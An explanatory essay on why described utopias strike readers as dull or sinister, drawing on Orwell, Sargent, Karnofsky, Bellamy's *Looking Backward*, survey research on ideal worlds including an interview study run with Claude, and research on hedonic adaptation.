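# Why described utopias strike readers as boring, sinister or unappealing

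## What is the complaint against described utopias?

A utopia is a described society that its author presents as ideal or far better than the present one. Thomas More coined the word for his 1516 book *Utopia*, and writers have described such societies ever since. Readers have long complained that they would not want to live in these places, which can sound boring or sinister. Often a reader will agree that nearly everything in a utopia would be an improvement and still not want to live there.

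George Orwell made the most sweeping version of the complaint in "Can Socialists Be Happy?", an essay he published under the name John Freeman in the left-wing British weekly *Tribune* in December 1943. He wrote that all efforts to describe permanent happiness have failed and that favourable utopias are "invariably unappetising". Much of the essay lists these failures.

Orwell began with H. G. Wells, whose novels *The Dream* and *Men Like Gods*, both from the early 1920s, show a future without war, poverty, dirt, disease or superstition. He doubted that anyone wanted to wake up in a garden suburb "infested by naked schoolmarms". William Morris's *News from Nowhere*, which depicts a socialist England where everyone is kind and reasonable, left him with an impression of "watery melancholy".

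Orwell found Jonathan Swift a stronger example, because nobody could blame Swift's failure on a lack of talent. He thought the early parts of *Gulliver's Travels* were probably the most devastating attack on human society ever written. In the last part Swift tries to describe creatures he admires, the Houyhnhnms, but Orwell found them dreary. They are rational horses who live without quarrels or insecurity, choose their mates on eugenic principles, avoid strong affection and seem rather glad to die.

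Orwell thought descriptions of heaven were no better. The Christian version is gold, jewels and hymns, and preachers who can terrify a congregation with hell fall back on words like "bliss" when they describe heaven. In the Greeks' Elysian fields it seems always to be twilight, and Olympus might be acceptable for a short visit. The Muslim paradise, which he said had 77 houris per man, struck him as a nightmare. He also found some pictures of plain sensual pleasure from Voltaire, Rabelais and Bruegel empty or vulgar.

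Orwell's evidence for this complaint is mostly his own taste, though he was well read. He offered little evidence about other people: a Catholic writer's remark about avoiding utopia, the existence of *Brave New World*, and a suggestion that Fascism drew on a wish to escape a too comfortable world. He was also arguing that socialists should name human brotherhood, rather than happiness, as their real objective and should avoid detailed forecasts. He still thought a better world was worth aiming for, such as one in which men no longer bled to death in the Russian snow.

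### The words and their history

Orwell told his readers that "utopia" means merely a non-existent place, which is half of More's pun. Perlego's study guide *Utopia vs. Dystopia* (2023) gives both halves, the Greek *outopia* ("no place") and *eutopia* ("good place").

It is useful to reserve "eutopia" for a society that really would be very good, however its description sounds. An author may describe a utopia that isn't a eutopia because they are wrong about what is good, or may describe a real eutopia badly. Scholars do not always use the word this way. In *In Defense of Utopia*, the political scientist Sargent (2006) defines a eutopia as a detailed, non-existent society that the author meant "a contemporaneous reader" to view as considerably better than the reader's own. By that definition, a society can be a eutopia even if a reader hates it.

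A dystopia is a described society that its author presents as bad. An anti-utopia is a dystopia that attacks utopian hopes by showing them fulfilled, as Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) does. Sargent reports a use of the word "dystopia" from 1747, spelled "dustopia". In 1868 John Stuart Mill told the House of Commons that the government were "dys-topians", because what they favoured was too bad to be practicable.

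Few modern readers would consider More's island a paradise. Sargent points out that its laws punish people with slavery for leaving town without permission. In an English utopia of 1579, a judge who takes a bribe has a leg cut off with a wooden saw. The historian J. C. Davis, whom Sargent quotes, thinks this is typical of the form, in which writers accept that people have failings and design institutions to contain them.

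"Utopia" became the name of a literary genre only in the nineteenth century, as Fitting notes in *A Short History of Utopian Studies* (2009). Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* (1888) and Morris's *News from Nowhere* appeared near the end of that century, and Wells continued the form into the twentieth. SF Encyclopedia also dates the first proliferation of dystopian images to the last decades of the nineteenth century, when Jules Verne, for instance, set a good city against a bad one in *The Begum's Fortune* (1879). The turn to dystopia therefore began before the wars and dictatorships usually seen as its cause, although they plainly contributed to it. E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" appeared in 1909, Yevgeny Zamyatin's *We* in 1921 and Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* in 1949.

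Morton (1952), in *The English Utopia*, a Marxist history, treated Forster and Huxley as replies to Wells, whose future Morton called a "cellophane" world. Morton also declared that no positive utopias could follow Wells, although the psychologist B. F. Skinner had already published one in 1948, *Walden Two*, about a small experimental community. Stock (2022), in *Twentieth-Century Utopian Literature*, lists several more, including Huxley's *Island* (1962), Ursula K. Le Guin's *The Dispossessed* (1974) and Ernest Callenbach's *Ecotopia* (1975). Writers continued to produce both positive and negative utopias after the First World War, but the negative ones attracted more attention, according to the survey chapter *Utopias, Dystopias, and Their Hybrid Variants in Europe and America*.

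Orwell accused favourable utopias of "postulating perfection", but Sargent replies that hardly any of them do. More did not pretend that his society was perfect, Bellamy wrote a sequel in which things had changed, and Wells describes the world of *Men Like Gods* as changing rapidly. The only perfect societies Sargent can think of are some myths of an earthly paradise and some popular late nineteenth-century heavens. If that is right, the heavens and the utopias on Orwell's list are different cases, and whatever makes eternal bliss tedious need not make Wells's future tedious. This doesn't fully answer the complaint, because Sargent accepts that utopian writers tend to build in safeguards against radical change (he thinks this natural in people who have finally got something to work), and a reader could easily take such a world for a finished one.

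### Four reactions

Someone who dislikes the sound of a utopia might mean any of these:

1. The book is dull to read.
2. I would not want to live there.
3. The society is bad.
4. The society is worse than ours.

Readers make three different complaints about described utopias. Some find the book dull, which is a judgement about the writing. Some would not want to move there, which is a fact about them, as they may have friends here, or habits, or a language that nobody there speaks. Others call the society bad, which is a moral or political judgement. A society could deserve that judgement and still be better than ours, which is also flawed.

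Orwell's comments on Wells show that a reader can find a utopia unappealing without judging it bad or even finding it dull. Orwell said it was impossible to deny that a world without Wells's list of evils is the kind "we all hope for", but then asked whether anyone actually wants to live in a Wellsian utopia. He did not call that world bad, and he could hardly have called it worse than the England of 1943, since he wanted to abolish the same things Wells did. He also treated dullness as a separate fault, writing that favourable utopias are "invariably" unappetising but only "usually" lacking in vitality.

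Much of the complaint's force comes from treating the four claims as interchangeable. Showing that utopian novels lack plot doesn't show whether a peaceful society would be worth having. Likewise, a reader's reluctance to move to Wells's future is weak evidence that people born there would be badly off.

### Dull, homogeneous and alien

The four reactions differ in what a reader might be claiming. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, instead sorts the complaints by what prompts them. He says utopias described in detail tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien.

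Described utopias sound dull because they lack conflict and challenge. People get satisfaction from overcoming difficulties, or just from contending with them. Karnofsky adds that much of friendship also depends on trouble, since people bond by getting through things together and jokes usually come at somebody's expense. A reader who pictures a world without trouble may therefore also be picturing shallower relationships without noticing.

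Described utopias sound homogeneous because a writer who wants to be specific has to pick a particular way of life, and any one way of life appeals to a small fraction of people. When readers imagine it applying to everyone, it looks as if somebody has taken choice away. Karnofsky suspects that this is why many utopias feel totalitarian.

The alien quality is more general. People value many things in their lives that they cannot easily name, so an invented world nearly always seems to have something missing. They are also used to improving things a step at a time, and find it hard to feel comfortable with a world too many steps away. Karnofsky thinks an accurate description of today's world could have sounded like a horrible dystopia to most people a thousand years ago, or even fifty.

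Karnofsky's main example is Wikipedia's summary of *Walden Two*. Members of Skinner's community work about four hours a day, can choose a new workplace daily, and spend the rest of their time on activities such as music, chess and tennis. Karnofsky remarks that each sentence sounds like an improvement on life today for most people, yet he pictures fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain. More detail makes it worse, since the community raises children collectively and treats personal thanks as taboo. Because he was reacting to a summary, dullness in the book itself is unlikely to explain his response. Others seem to have similar reactions, since none of the utopian descriptions he tried out on several hundred people averaged as high as 4 on a 5-point scale.

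The headings do not correspond exactly to the four reactions. "Dull" covers both a tedious book and a tedious life, which are different problems. "Homogeneous" most easily supports a charge that the society is bad. "Alien" may give a reader a reason not to move there, but no ground for criticising the society. Karnofsky reads Orwell as objecting to dullness, which fits the Houyhnhnms. It fits the garden suburb less well, because Orwell seems to have recoiled at least as much from its strangeness.

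### A utopia that readers wanted

Orwell left Bellamy's *Looking Backward* off his list, and the book is hard to explain for anyone who holds that every utopia fails. Its hero, a wealthy Bostonian, goes into a hypnotic trance in 1887 and wakes in 2000. The state owns all industry. Everyone serves in an "industrial army" from the age of 21 to 45, then retires, and draws an annual allowance on what Bellamy called a credit card. Homes receive music through a sort of telephone, and awnings cover the pavements when it rains. Going by Karnofsky's headings, the book should have been quickly forgotten.

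Bellamy's *Looking Backward* got mixed early reviews, according to Kopp, who has written a history of Bellamy's following in Oregon. The *Saturday Review* in London called it "a stupid book", while the *New York Tribune* thought it a brilliant success. Sales were slow until a cheap edition came out in June 1888. At its peak the novel sold more than a thousand copies a day, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2014), and by 1891 it had sold nearly half a million. Jacobin's *Bellamy and Morris's Dueling Utopias* (2025) ranks it behind only *Uncle Tom's Cabin* among American books of the century, although the Clements Library's *Pair 18* says historians argue a lot about second place.

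The political clubs formed by Bellamy's admirers are better evidence than the novel's half a million sales that readers wanted the society it described. They were called Nationalist Clubs, after the plan to nationalise industry, and the first met in Boston in January 1889. Kopp counts nearly fifty within a year, and Jacobin gives a total of more than 162. The Farmers' Alliance, a movement of rural reformers, offered the book in paperback for fifty cents. In Coquille City, a small town in Oregon, the new club proposed to debate how people could do without money and how "millionaires and paupers can be wiped out".

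Even so, some club members may have wanted Bellamy's reforms without wanting to serve in his industrial army, just as Orwell shared Wells's aims but did not want to live in Wells's future. But they were working to bring about Bellamy's economy in the country where they and their children would have to live, which took much more commitment than finding it tolerable to read about.

Readers eventually turned away from Bellamy's book, though it had a revival in the Depression. In 1935 the philosopher John Dewey and two others each ranked it second only to Marx's *Das Kapital* among the most influential books of the previous fifty years. But by 1983 the historian John L. Thomas, whom Kopp quotes, was calling it a "literary curiosity". Thomas argued that Americans had since seen fascism and dictatorship and had grown rich, so they found little to admire in Bellamy's social engineering and deplored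 the loss of political freedom.

So a book can attract its contemporaries and repel later readers, and the difference may simply reflect their circumstances. Morton stresses the labour unrest behind the novel and quotes its narrator's recollection that strikes had been nearly incessant since the crisis of 1873, with few labourers in steady work for more than a few months at a time. A reader living in those conditions will mainly notice the guaranteed job and retirement at 45, while a reader in 1983 who already has a job and a credit card will notice the army. Orwell partly recognised this when he remarked that pictures of heaven vary from age to age, and that overworked people imagined endless rest.

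Bellamy had hostile readers from the start, so the passage of time is only part of the explanation. Morris reviewed *Looking Backward* in the socialist paper *Commonweal* in June 1889, scathingly by Jacobin's account, and then wrote *News from Nowhere* in response. Bellamy's review of that book was mostly friendly, though he wished Morris had been more definite about economics. Morris could not stand Bellamy's ideal, even though both were socialists writing within a few years of each other. Taken literally, Orwell's "invariably" is wrong, but it still seems true that no described utopia has appealed to nearly everyone, and that even a very popular one may lose its appeal when its readers' troubles change.

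### Two conclusions

Orwell summed up his catalogue by saying that human beings are "not able to describe, nor perhaps to imagine" happiness except through contrast. Most of the later argument is about whether people can imagine happiness without contrast but fail to describe it, or cannot imagine it at all.

One explanation is that ideal worlds are merely hard to describe. Karnofsky thinks the trouble lies in the structure of the descriptions and that the idea of a vastly better world is not doomed. If so, people have a real preference among possible worlds, but bad descriptions interfere with it.

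The other possibility is that no such preference exists. A stable preference is a ranking that stays the same when the options are described differently or when someone asks again. Perhaps people have stable preferences about wages and illness but none about whole societies. If so, they make up their reaction to a utopia on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

Karnofsky's reaction to *Walden Two* fits either conclusion. He approved of the sentences in the summary but recoiled from the world they described. The summary could have left out what would have made that world attractive, or he could have had no settled view of such a place. The decline of *Looking Backward* doesn't settle the question either, because those who joined the clubs and those who later disliked the book were different people in different circumstances. Better evidence would come from the same people judging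 the same world under several descriptions. Their judgements should settle as the descriptions get fuller if ideal worlds are only hard to describe, but should keep changing with the wording, however much detail is added, if people have no settled preferences about such worlds.

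## What do people say when they are asked about ideal worlds?

Researchers have asked ordinary people about ideal worlds in four main ways. They have asked them to rate a utopia someone else wrote, rate a single feature of one, choose how much of a good thing they would like, or describe their own ideal society. People rate single features very highly and whole utopias less highly. When they can choose the amount of a good thing, most choose less than the maximum.

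No study described here asked the same people to judge one world under several descriptions, so the results can't show whether people have stable preferences about ideal worlds. But the results come from thousands of people, whereas Orwell relied mainly on his own taste.

### Rating somebody else's utopia

Karnofsky collected utopias from existing writing, mostly fiction, picked the ones he found most appealing, and added several he wrote himself. He then asked several hundred people to rate them through Positly, an online survey service. Even these utopias all averaged below 4 out of 5.

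Single features scored much higher. Karnofsky reported in *Visualizing Utopia* that "no one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and "there is no discrimination by race or gender" all averaged 4.5 or more.

One likely reason is that each of these features removes something bad and leaves the rest of life alone. A description of a full utopia also has to cover things like how people spend their days or who brings up the children, and each added detail is something else a reader might dislike. If each of ten features put off one reader in ten, independently of the others, only about 35 percent of readers would find nothing to object to. A whole utopia could be rated lower than its parts even if everyone had firm views.

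An average below 4 isn't necessarily a bad score either, since an average of 3.8, for example, would mean that most people rather liked the description. Karnofsky's two essays don't give the scores of individual utopias. The poll is evidence that no utopia on his list appealed to nearly everyone, but it is weaker evidence that people dislike utopias in general.

The winning description was of a world centered on freedom, where people may live as they please so long as they leave others alone. They can trade in anything, and they decide how to spend their days and how their children are taught. Technology has made everyone rich enough to afford whatever they want. A utopia that Karnofsky centered on government did very badly, which surprised him because his participants overwhelmingly identified with the political left.

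Karnofsky compares the winner to the proposal in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Nozick describes a framework utopia, whose rules let people choose among many communities and don't prescribe a single way of life. The winning description doesn't mention communities, but it lets readers imagine still doing whatever they already enjoy.

This description also has an unfair advantage, since it ends with everyone feeling "happy, wealthy, and fulfilled" and having strong friendships. That leaves a reader who accepts it with little to worry about. But Karnofsky also tested a version without that ending, and it still came third. The other descriptions in the top five stressed abundance, so part of the attraction may have been the wealth, which makes the freedom to do anything more valuable.

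The result for the government-run utopia is weaker evidence than it looks. Karnofsky wrote the description himself, and another writer might have made that world sound better, as Bellamy did in 1888. His participants were also people who take surveys online, and conservatives were underrepresented among them. More conservative participants might have ranked the utopias differently, although they probably wouldn't have rated the government-run one higher.

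### Choosing how much of a good thing

Hornsey, Bain and colleagues, in *How much is enough in a perfect world?* (2018), asked people to choose how much of various good things they would have in an ideal world. They were testing a common assumption, especially in economics, that people would take as much as possible of anything good if nothing stopped them. They surveyed 2,392 people in nine places, then repeated the survey in 27. The abstract gives 6,239 participants for the second survey, but the final sample was 5,650 after the researchers removed people who failed an attention check.

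Most questions used a scale from 0 to 100. The health question was "If you could choose your level of health, what level would you choose?" Zero meant completely unhealthy and 100 completely healthy. Similar questions covered freedom, pleasure and self-esteem. The happiness scale ran from "only sadness, no happiness ever" to "only happiness, no sadness ever".

Average answers were mostly between 70 and 80. In the first survey, more than a third of people chose 100 for health, but fewer than one in ten chose it for happiness. A utopia where everyone is happy all the time would therefore give most of these people more happiness than they said they wanted.

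The labels may explain some of this. Complete health has no obvious drawback, but a life with "no sadness ever" would rule out grieving for a friend, and "continuous pleasure", the top of the pleasure scale, sounds tiring. Someone who stopped at 80 may have wanted a great deal of happiness but disliked the wording at the end of the scale. Some people also avoid the ends of any scale.

Two kinds of question set no upper limit on answers. One asked people what IQ they would choose for themselves, next to a diagram that marked 100 as average and 160 as exceptionally gifted. The average choice in the first survey was about 123, after the researchers capped a few enormous answers at 228. The diagram probably biased answers towards the range it showed, but most people chose to be only fairly bright even though they could have chosen to be geniuses.

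The other asked, "If you could choose how long you lived, how long would that be?" People answered once assuming they would age normally and once imagining a magic pill that gave them eternal youth, and they could write "forever" both times. In the first survey, the median answer was 90 years with normal ageing and 120 with the pill. Even with the pill, only 29.3 percent wanted to live forever.

The question about the pill leaves out whether a person's family and friends would get it too, and whether someone who chose "forever" could later change their mind. A person who wrote 100 may have been picturing living for centuries while the people they loved died. Karnofsky similarly filled in what the summary of *Walden Two* left out and disliked the result.

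The lifespan answers also varied far more between the two surveys than the ratings did. The table compares the nine places that Hornsey and colleagues surveyed twice.

| Place | Personal ideals, first survey (0–100) | Personal ideals, second survey (0–100) | Median lifespan with pill, first survey | Median lifespan with pill, second survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 79.3 | 79.6 | 150 | 150 |
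| Chile | 79.5 | 74.7 | 127.5 | 150 |
| China | 76.7 | 78.7 | 199.5 | 120 |
| Hong Kong | 72.9 | 69.6 | 99 | 100 |
| India | 75.1 | 75.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Japan | 73.1 | 71.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Peru | 79.3 | 74.9 | 150 | 500 |
| Russia | 76.1 | 72.4 | 150 | 150 |
| United States | 81.0 | 81.4 | 150 | 250 |

Between the two surveys, no place's average rating moved by as much as five points, but Peru's median lifespan rose from 150 to 500 and China's fell from about 200 to 120. Different people took each survey, so the changes don't show that anyone changed their mind.

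The jumps may occur because some people wrote a number near 100 and others wrote "forever". The median would then fall between the two groups, where there are few answers, so a small change in the size of either group would move it a long way.

Hornsey and colleagues were mainly interested in culture, and predicted more modest ideals in cultures shaped by Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism, which they call "holistic". These traditions tend to treat good and bad experiences as connected and always changing, so pursuing one without the other makes less sense. The first survey counted China, Hong Kong, India and Japan as holistic, and the second added Singapore and South Korea.

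The prediction held for personal ideals, which averaged about 74 in holistic cultures and 80 elsewhere in the first survey, and 72 and 78 in the second. With the pill, the median ideal lifespan was 100 years in holistic cultures and 150 elsewhere in both surveys. Indonesia and the Philippines, which are Asian but not holistic by this definition, had some of the highest personal ideals, so a general Asian habit of avoiding the ends of scales is unlikely to explain the gap. But the researchers did not measure holistic thinking directly, and most of the variation was among people in the same kind of culture, with culture accounting for only about 3 or 4 percent.

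The survey also asked people what levels of friendliness, morality, equality of opportunity, ambition, freedom, creativity, technological advance, national security and freedom from crime they would choose for their own country. The answers averaged about 72 in the first survey, and the gap between cultures nearly disappeared. People again asked for less than perfection, though some of the labels make that easy to understand, since few people would want a country with "absolute ambition in all things".

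Hornsey and colleagues suggest that participants may have found a perfect society more abstract and harder to think about than a perfect life, which would make their answers about society noisier. If so, readers of utopian novels have to make the harder kind of judgement.

### Describing an ideal of one's own

The psychologist Julian Fernando has led much of the research on the ideal societies people imagine for themselves. In the 2019 review *More Than Idyll Speculation*, Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues define a utopia as "an ideal or best possible society which is hoped or wished for". This definition covers more than described societies, because it includes utopias that exist only in somebody's head.

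In one set of experiments, the team asked people to imagine their own utopia and write about it. Afterwards, participants reported less satisfaction with their society and a stronger wish to change it. The exercise didn't make them more inclined to use utopia as an escape. So ordinary people can describe an ideal society when asked, and find it attractive enough to want to act.

The order mattered, however. When people thought about their present society before their utopia, they became less motivated to change society and more satisfied with it. Orwell would probably have welcomed this result, since it suggests that the motivation came from comparing the ideal with the present. The ideal may still have an appeal of its own, because the experiments measured people's wish to act and their view of today's society, and someone could want to live in a world without feeling moved to build it.

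People's ideals also differ. In *Profiles of an Ideal Society*, Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2022) studied samples from Australia, China, the United Kingdom and the United States, and found that a majority converged on four visions, which they called Modern Green, Primitivist, Futurist and Religious. All four visions appeared in every country, but in different proportions.

Disagreement of this kind could keep every utopia's average rating down, even if each person had an ideal they loved. Suppose a population splits equally among four utopias, and everyone rates their own a 5 and the other three a 3. Each utopia then averages 3.5. To average 4, a utopia would need an average rating of nearly 3.7 from the people who prefer a different one. Karnofsky's results are about what one would expect from a population like this, so they could arise even if everyone knew what they wanted.

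Fernando's team also tested two utopias of its own, as the 2019 review describes. In the Green utopia, people used sustainable technology and protected habitats, and nobody lived in poverty. In the Sci-Fi utopia, advanced technology satisfied people's desires and made them prosperous. People who imagined the Green utopia and liked it became more willing to work for social change and gave more to an environmental charity. The Sci-Fi utopia had no such effect, even on people who liked it.

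An environmental charity is an odd test of enthusiasm for a high-tech future, but the Sci-Fi utopia also failed on the more general measures. Fernando and colleagues suggest that people may think such a future is coming anyway, or that experts will build it. Their participants also expected the Green society to be warmer and have more positive emotion, although they thought the two societies were about equally competent. People tend to believe that societies become colder as they advance, so readers may assume a society is cold if its description mentions only technology and wealth.

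People may also dislike utopias because they distrust utopian thinking itself, or think of it as something for the left. Fernando, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Utopianism and Politics*, using seven samples from the United States and Australia, collected between 2015 and 2023 and totalling 1,413 people. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 7 with four statements in favour of utopian thinking, such as "I often think about what an ideal society might look like", and four against it, such as "Dreaming about an ideal society could be dangerous".

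On a scale with a midpoint of 4, average agreement with the favourable statements ranged from 4.1 to 4.8, and with the hostile ones from 2.5 to 3.8. People were mildly interested rather than hostile. In the United States, people at both political extremes were somewhat keener on utopian thinking than people in the centre. In Australia the left was keener.

The researchers also saw signs of a recent rise on the Australian right. Only 32 of the 630 people in the two latest Australian samples placed themselves at the two most right-wing points of the political scale, so the finding could easily disappear in a larger survey. None of the seven samples was representative of its country. The utopian thinking scale measures how people feel about imagining ideal societies in general, and somebody who enjoys that may still dislike every utopia they read.

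### Why the methods give different answers

The methods differ in how much control they give the person answering. People rating Karnofsky's utopias had to judge each one as a whole, while people describing their own can drop whatever they dislike and stay vague about awkward details, such as who collects the rubbish. They also don't need anyone else to approve of the result. In a fair comparison, strangers would rate these personal utopias, and the people who described them would rate them again some months later without being told whose they were.

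Questions about single features or levels of goods have a different weakness in that they let people ignore trade-offs. Hornsey's participants could choose both complete freedom and complete security without considering whether one might limit the other. A society has to make such trade-offs, and readers of a utopia may object to the ones its author made.

*What Do People Want?*, an economics working paper whose abstract appeared on Slashdot, uses more than a million choices made by 3,358 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks. The choices covered 126 aspects of well-being, and the researchers used them to estimate how much people value one more point of each aspect relative to the others. This reveals priorities that would be hidden if people could freely choose the level of every aspect. But the choices concerned improvements to the respondents'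 own lives, and adding up the values of all 126 aspects would not necessarily predict how someone would feel about a whole society that had them.

Nearly all of this research relies on people who take surveys online. They are probably more comfortable with technology than average, and they may be answering quickly for money. Hornsey's samples cover the most countries, but the people in the first survey were relatively educated, with 41 percent holding a bachelor's or other higher education degree. The samples are good enough to show that tastes vary, but they are a poor guide to what share of humanity would want any particular world.

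### Recent surveys about the future

Large surveys in 2025 and 2026 asked about the future mainly in connection with AI, and many dealt with policy. In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults, three-quarters wanted strong regulation of AI development. In *Built on Shared Knowledge*, CIP asked 1,041 people in 64 countries what they wanted from the wealth that AI might create. People could answer these questions about how to reach a future, or how to divide its wealth, without having an ideal world in mind.

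In the largest study, *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026), Anthropic invited users of its AI model Claude to be interviewed by a version of Claude during one week in December 2025, and 80,508 people took part. The interviewer asked, "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" Claude then sorted each person's answer into one main category.

The largest group, 18.8 percent, wanted to do better or more meaningful work. Others wanted personal growth, help organising their lives, more free time or financial independence. Only 9.4 percent mainly wanted AI to solve large social problems such as poverty and disease. But participants were asked what AI would do "for you", which invites a personal answer, so the low figure doesn't mean that people care little about society. The participants were also volunteers who already used the product.

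The answers to follow-up questions are more informative. Many people began by talking about productivity, but when the interviewer asked what they hoped it would make possible, they talked about life outside work. Someone who had asked for automated emails said they wanted more time with their family. One office worker in Colombia was pleased that AI had left an evening free for cooking with their mother. These people may have wanted such things all along, or they may have worked it out as they talked, and the study doesn't show which.

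These wishes are much more modest than anything in Bellamy or Wells, and many are for relief from a present burden. That fits Orwell's view of happiness, but people who are asked what a tool could do for them will naturally mention chores.

A workshop described in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) came closer to asking about a whole society. Its organisers told participants to imagine that ten years had passed and to "picture the world you want to live in". The participants described a world of shared prosperity in which everyone had the means to live with dignity. They also wanted justice, community, democratic government, control over their own lives and a healthy environment.

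People who attend a workshop on openness in AI probably share many values, so their agreement isn't surprising. Their answers also resemble the individual features that did so well in Karnofsky's poll. Dignity and community are hard to object to, and the themes don't specify what people in that world would do on an ordinary day. Those details of daily life are where readers of *Walden Two* start to have doubts.

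## Why does lasting happiness read as boring?

One doubt about an ordinary day in utopia is that it would be boring. Happiness may wear off when it lasts, which would leave the residents as bored as the reader. Or contented people may just make poor characters, so that only the reader is bored.

Orwell's explanation was mainly about happiness, which he thought people can picture only as relief from effort or pain. This view is called the contrast account. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, gave an explanation about stories. His *Serious Stories* (2009) argued that fiction needs conflict, so the best story and the best life have to meet different criteria. Both explanations could be true of the same book, but only Orwell's gives anyone a reason not to live in the book's utopia.

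### The Cratchits and the man with toothache

Orwell thought Charles Dickens was almost the only modern writer who could portray happiness convincingly. His example was the Cratchit family's Christmas dinner in *A Christmas Carol*. Bob Cratchit is a poor clerk with a sick son, and the family live amid pawnshops and sweated labour. They are in high spirits at the dinner because for once they have enough to eat. Orwell thought their happiness was convincing because Christmas comes only once a year.

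He gave a similar explanation of medieval songs about spring. Spring meant fresh milk, meat and vegetables after months of salt pork in a smoky hut, so the singers had reason to be cheerful.

Orwell thought that utopian writers take a pleasure of this kind and try to make it permanent. He compared them to a man with toothache who thinks happiness consists in not having toothache. The end of the pain would feel wonderful, but within a few weeks he would stop noticing his teeth. Eternal bliss fails for the same reason, because eventually there is nothing left to contrast it with.

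Orwell makes two claims without separating them. The first is that people can't describe happiness, and perhaps can't imagine it, without contrast. The second, which he makes with the toothache comparison, is about life. He says the utopians wanted to prolong something that was valuable only while it was temporary. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second. A reader may need the pawnshops to feel the Cratchits' pleasure, while a family that eats well every night still enjoys dinner.

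Orwell's examples of lasting happiness are very repetitive. In Voltaire's *La Pucelle*, a king and his mistress are "always happy", and they spend their time feasting, drinking, hunting and making love. Orwell asked who wouldn't sicken of this after a few weeks. Probably most people would, but they might be sick of repeating the same four activities rather than of being happy.

### What happens when life gets better

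Psychologists have studied the claim about life as hedonic adaptation, the return of mood towards a baseline after good or bad events. Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell proposed a strong version in their 1971 chapter "Hedonic Relativism and Planning the Good Society".

*Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* (Luhmann and Intelisano, 2018) describes the theory that people judge each new experience against a level set by their past experiences and by what other people have. A pleasure raises that level, so the next one has to be greater to feel as good. Brickman and Campbell called this a hedonic treadmill and concluded that the happiest adult is one who had "a moderately unhappy childhood". According to Replication Index's (2026) summary of Brickman's own 1975 version, people have no fixed ideal to measure their lives against, so the same life can seem good or bad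 depending on how good the previous year was.

In 1999 the researchers Shane Frederick and George Loewenstein expressed adaptation in two formulas, which can be written like this:

- new level = a × latest experience + (1 − a) × old level
- pleasure = c + f(experience − level)

The level is what a person is used to, and *a*, which ranges from 0 to 1, is how quickly they get used to things. The function *f* turns the gap between the experience and the level into pleasure or displeasure. The constant *c* is whatever is good or bad about an experience regardless of what came before. If happiness is only contrast, *c* is always zero.

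Suppose a hungry day counts as 0 for the Cratchits and a day with roast goose as 10, *a* is one half, and pleasure equals the gap between the day and what they are used to. On Christmas Day they are used to 0, so the goose gives them 10 units of pleasure. If somebody then sends them a goose every day, the second gives 5 units, the third 2.5 and the seventh less than 0.2, which illustrates Orwell's point about eternal bliss.

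But these assumptions don't favour Dickens's Christmas either. If the family go hungry again on Boxing Day, they are used to 5 and get 0, so they feel 5 units below neutral. The next day they feel 2.5 below, and so on, until the disappointment has cancelled the pleasure of the feast. A goose every day gives them 20 units in total before the pleasure fades. So even if happiness were only contrast, it wouldn't follow that a treat in a poor life is better than permanent plenty. Orwell didn't think it was better either, and said that socialists were clearly not aiming at the world Dickens described.

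If *c* is always zero, a permanent toothache also stops mattering, because the sufferer gets used to it. In *Beyond the hedonic treadmill*, Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006) illustrate how implausible this is by pointing out that a sick beggar without family or friends would be as happy as a healthy billionaire surrounded by people who love him.

Suppose instead that *c* is −5 for toothache. After years of it, the man still feels 5 units below neutral. When a dentist cures him, he is delighted for a few days and then stops noticing his teeth, but he is 5 units better off every day for the rest of his life. He was right to want the tooth out, even though he was wrong to expect permanent joy. Much of what Wells abolished in his utopias, such as hunger, disease and fear, could be like toothache. Wells's readers see only people who take their health for granted, which doesn't look like much of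 an achievement.

### How complete is adaptation?

The study that made the treadmill famous is weak. In 1978 Brickman and two colleagues compared 22 lottery winners and 29 people paralysed in accidents with a comparison group of 22 other people. The winners were not significantly happier than the comparison group. The paralysed people were happier than might be expected, but Diener and colleagues calculate that they were still about 0.75 standard deviations less happy than the comparison group, which is a large difference. The researchers measured everybody only once, so nobody knows how happy the winners and the paralysed people had been before. Oswald and Winkelmann analysed later German data on lottery winners in *Lottery Wins and Satisfaction* and found that winning does make people more satisfied with their income.

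Better studies follow the same people for years. On average, Germans who married became more satisfied for a while, then returned roughly to their earlier level. Widows and widowers took about eight years to recover almost fully. People who became severely disabled hardly adapted over an average of seven years of follow-up. Those certified as fully disabled ended up 1.2 standard deviations less satisfied than before.

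Even the result for marriage is less bleak than it looks. Luhmann and Intelisano describe a study that compared people who married with similar people who stayed single. The single people became less satisfied over the same years, so those who married were probably still more satisfied than if they had stayed single.

Diener and colleagues also reject the idea that people return to a neutral state. In one large international survey, 80 percent of respondents said they were very happy or quite happy. If people normally feel this way, a utopia whose citizens had fully adapted to it would still be fairly cheerful.

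However, a utopia improves a whole society, and changes in one person's life may be a poor guide to how that affects happiness. Diener and colleagues compare countries and find that people in rich countries that respect human rights report greater well-being. If people adapted completely, only recent changes in their country would matter, but its long-term level of wealth predicts happiness better than changes in wealth do. Countries differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that prosperity causes the difference. Another well-known finding, which points the other way, is that average happiness in stable countries has barely risen as incomes have grown.

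*The Half-Life of Happiness* (Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga, 2015) describes what may be the closest thing to a utopian experiment, in which randomly chosen slum dwellers received better housing. After sixteen months, they felt substantially better about their lives. About eight months later, 60 percent of that gain had gone. Orwell would have predicted the fall. But the remaining 40 percent is what one would expect if a decent house has some value that doesn't depend on having recently lived in a bad one. A longer study would be needed to see whether that part lasts.

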